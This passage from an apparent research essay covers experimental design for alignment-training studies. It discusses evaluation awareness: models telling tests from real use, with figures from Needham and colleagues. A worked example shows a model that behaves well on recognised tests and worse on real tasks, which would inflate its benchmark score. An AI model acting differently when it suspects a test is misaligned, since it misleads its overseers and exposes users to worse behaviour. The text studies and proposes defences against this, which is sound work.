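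Running several seeds would cost less than the price of a full run suggests. Tice and colleagues put a full run at about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $35,000, and cite limited resources as the reason for using one seed. Midtraining and post-training use only about a tenth of the tokens, so repeating those stages from the shared pretrained checkpoint would cost roughly $3,500 per run. At that price, ten runs, five with each kind of document, would cost about as much as one full run.

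The suite wouldn't show whether other documents work better. Li and colleagues had more success with documents that explain a spec, but they also used different models and fine-tuning. Agreement between the groups also wouldn't show that the chat scenarios resemble what users do, or that the models would behave the same way if nothing in a scenario suggested a test.

### Models that recognise a test

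Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC-ROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the human baseline was 0.92. Both models and people found agentic evaluations easier to spot than chat ones. Answering a direct question about a transcript doesn't prove that a model considers whether it is being tested when nobody asks, or that it changes its behaviour as a result.

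If it does, a recipe that teaches a model to recognise tests can beat one that teaches it to behave well. Suppose a model trained with recipe A misbehaves in 10 per cent of scenarios whether or not it suspects a test. A model trained with recipe B misbehaves in 2 per cent of the scenarios it recognises as tests and 20 per cent of the rest. If it recognises 80 per cent of the sealed scenarios, its score is:

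0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 per cent

Recipe B wins the frozen comparison by 4.4 points. But if its model treats only 5 per cent of real tasks as tests, it will misbehave in 19.1 per cent of real tasks, nearly twice as often as recipe A's model. Sealing the questions doesn't prevent this, because the model can identify a test by its style without having seen its content. Adding seeds and questions would measure recipe B's lead more precisely, but the lead would still be misleading.

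Alignment midtraining could plausibly teach this kind of recognition, because many of the documents describe AIs in the sort of dilemma that safety researchers use as tests. OpenAI says future studies should control for evaluation awareness, but did not measure it. Its chat results are consistent with this explanation, since both aligned and misaligned documents would familiarise a model with such dilemmas, and models trained on either kind did at least as well as the one trained without them. The results are equally consistent with OpenAI's own suggestion that the documents made alignment failures more salient to the model and so helped it learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning.

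More realistic tests reduce the problem. The Google DeepMind team checked the realism of each scenario at the start of its automated audits, and OpenAI's deception test continues conversations from real ChatGPT traffic. The sycophancy group could also freeze two versions of each sealed scenario, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and have people check that the two are otherwise equally difficult. The group could then specify in its plan that recipe B does not win if it leads only on the version with the signs.
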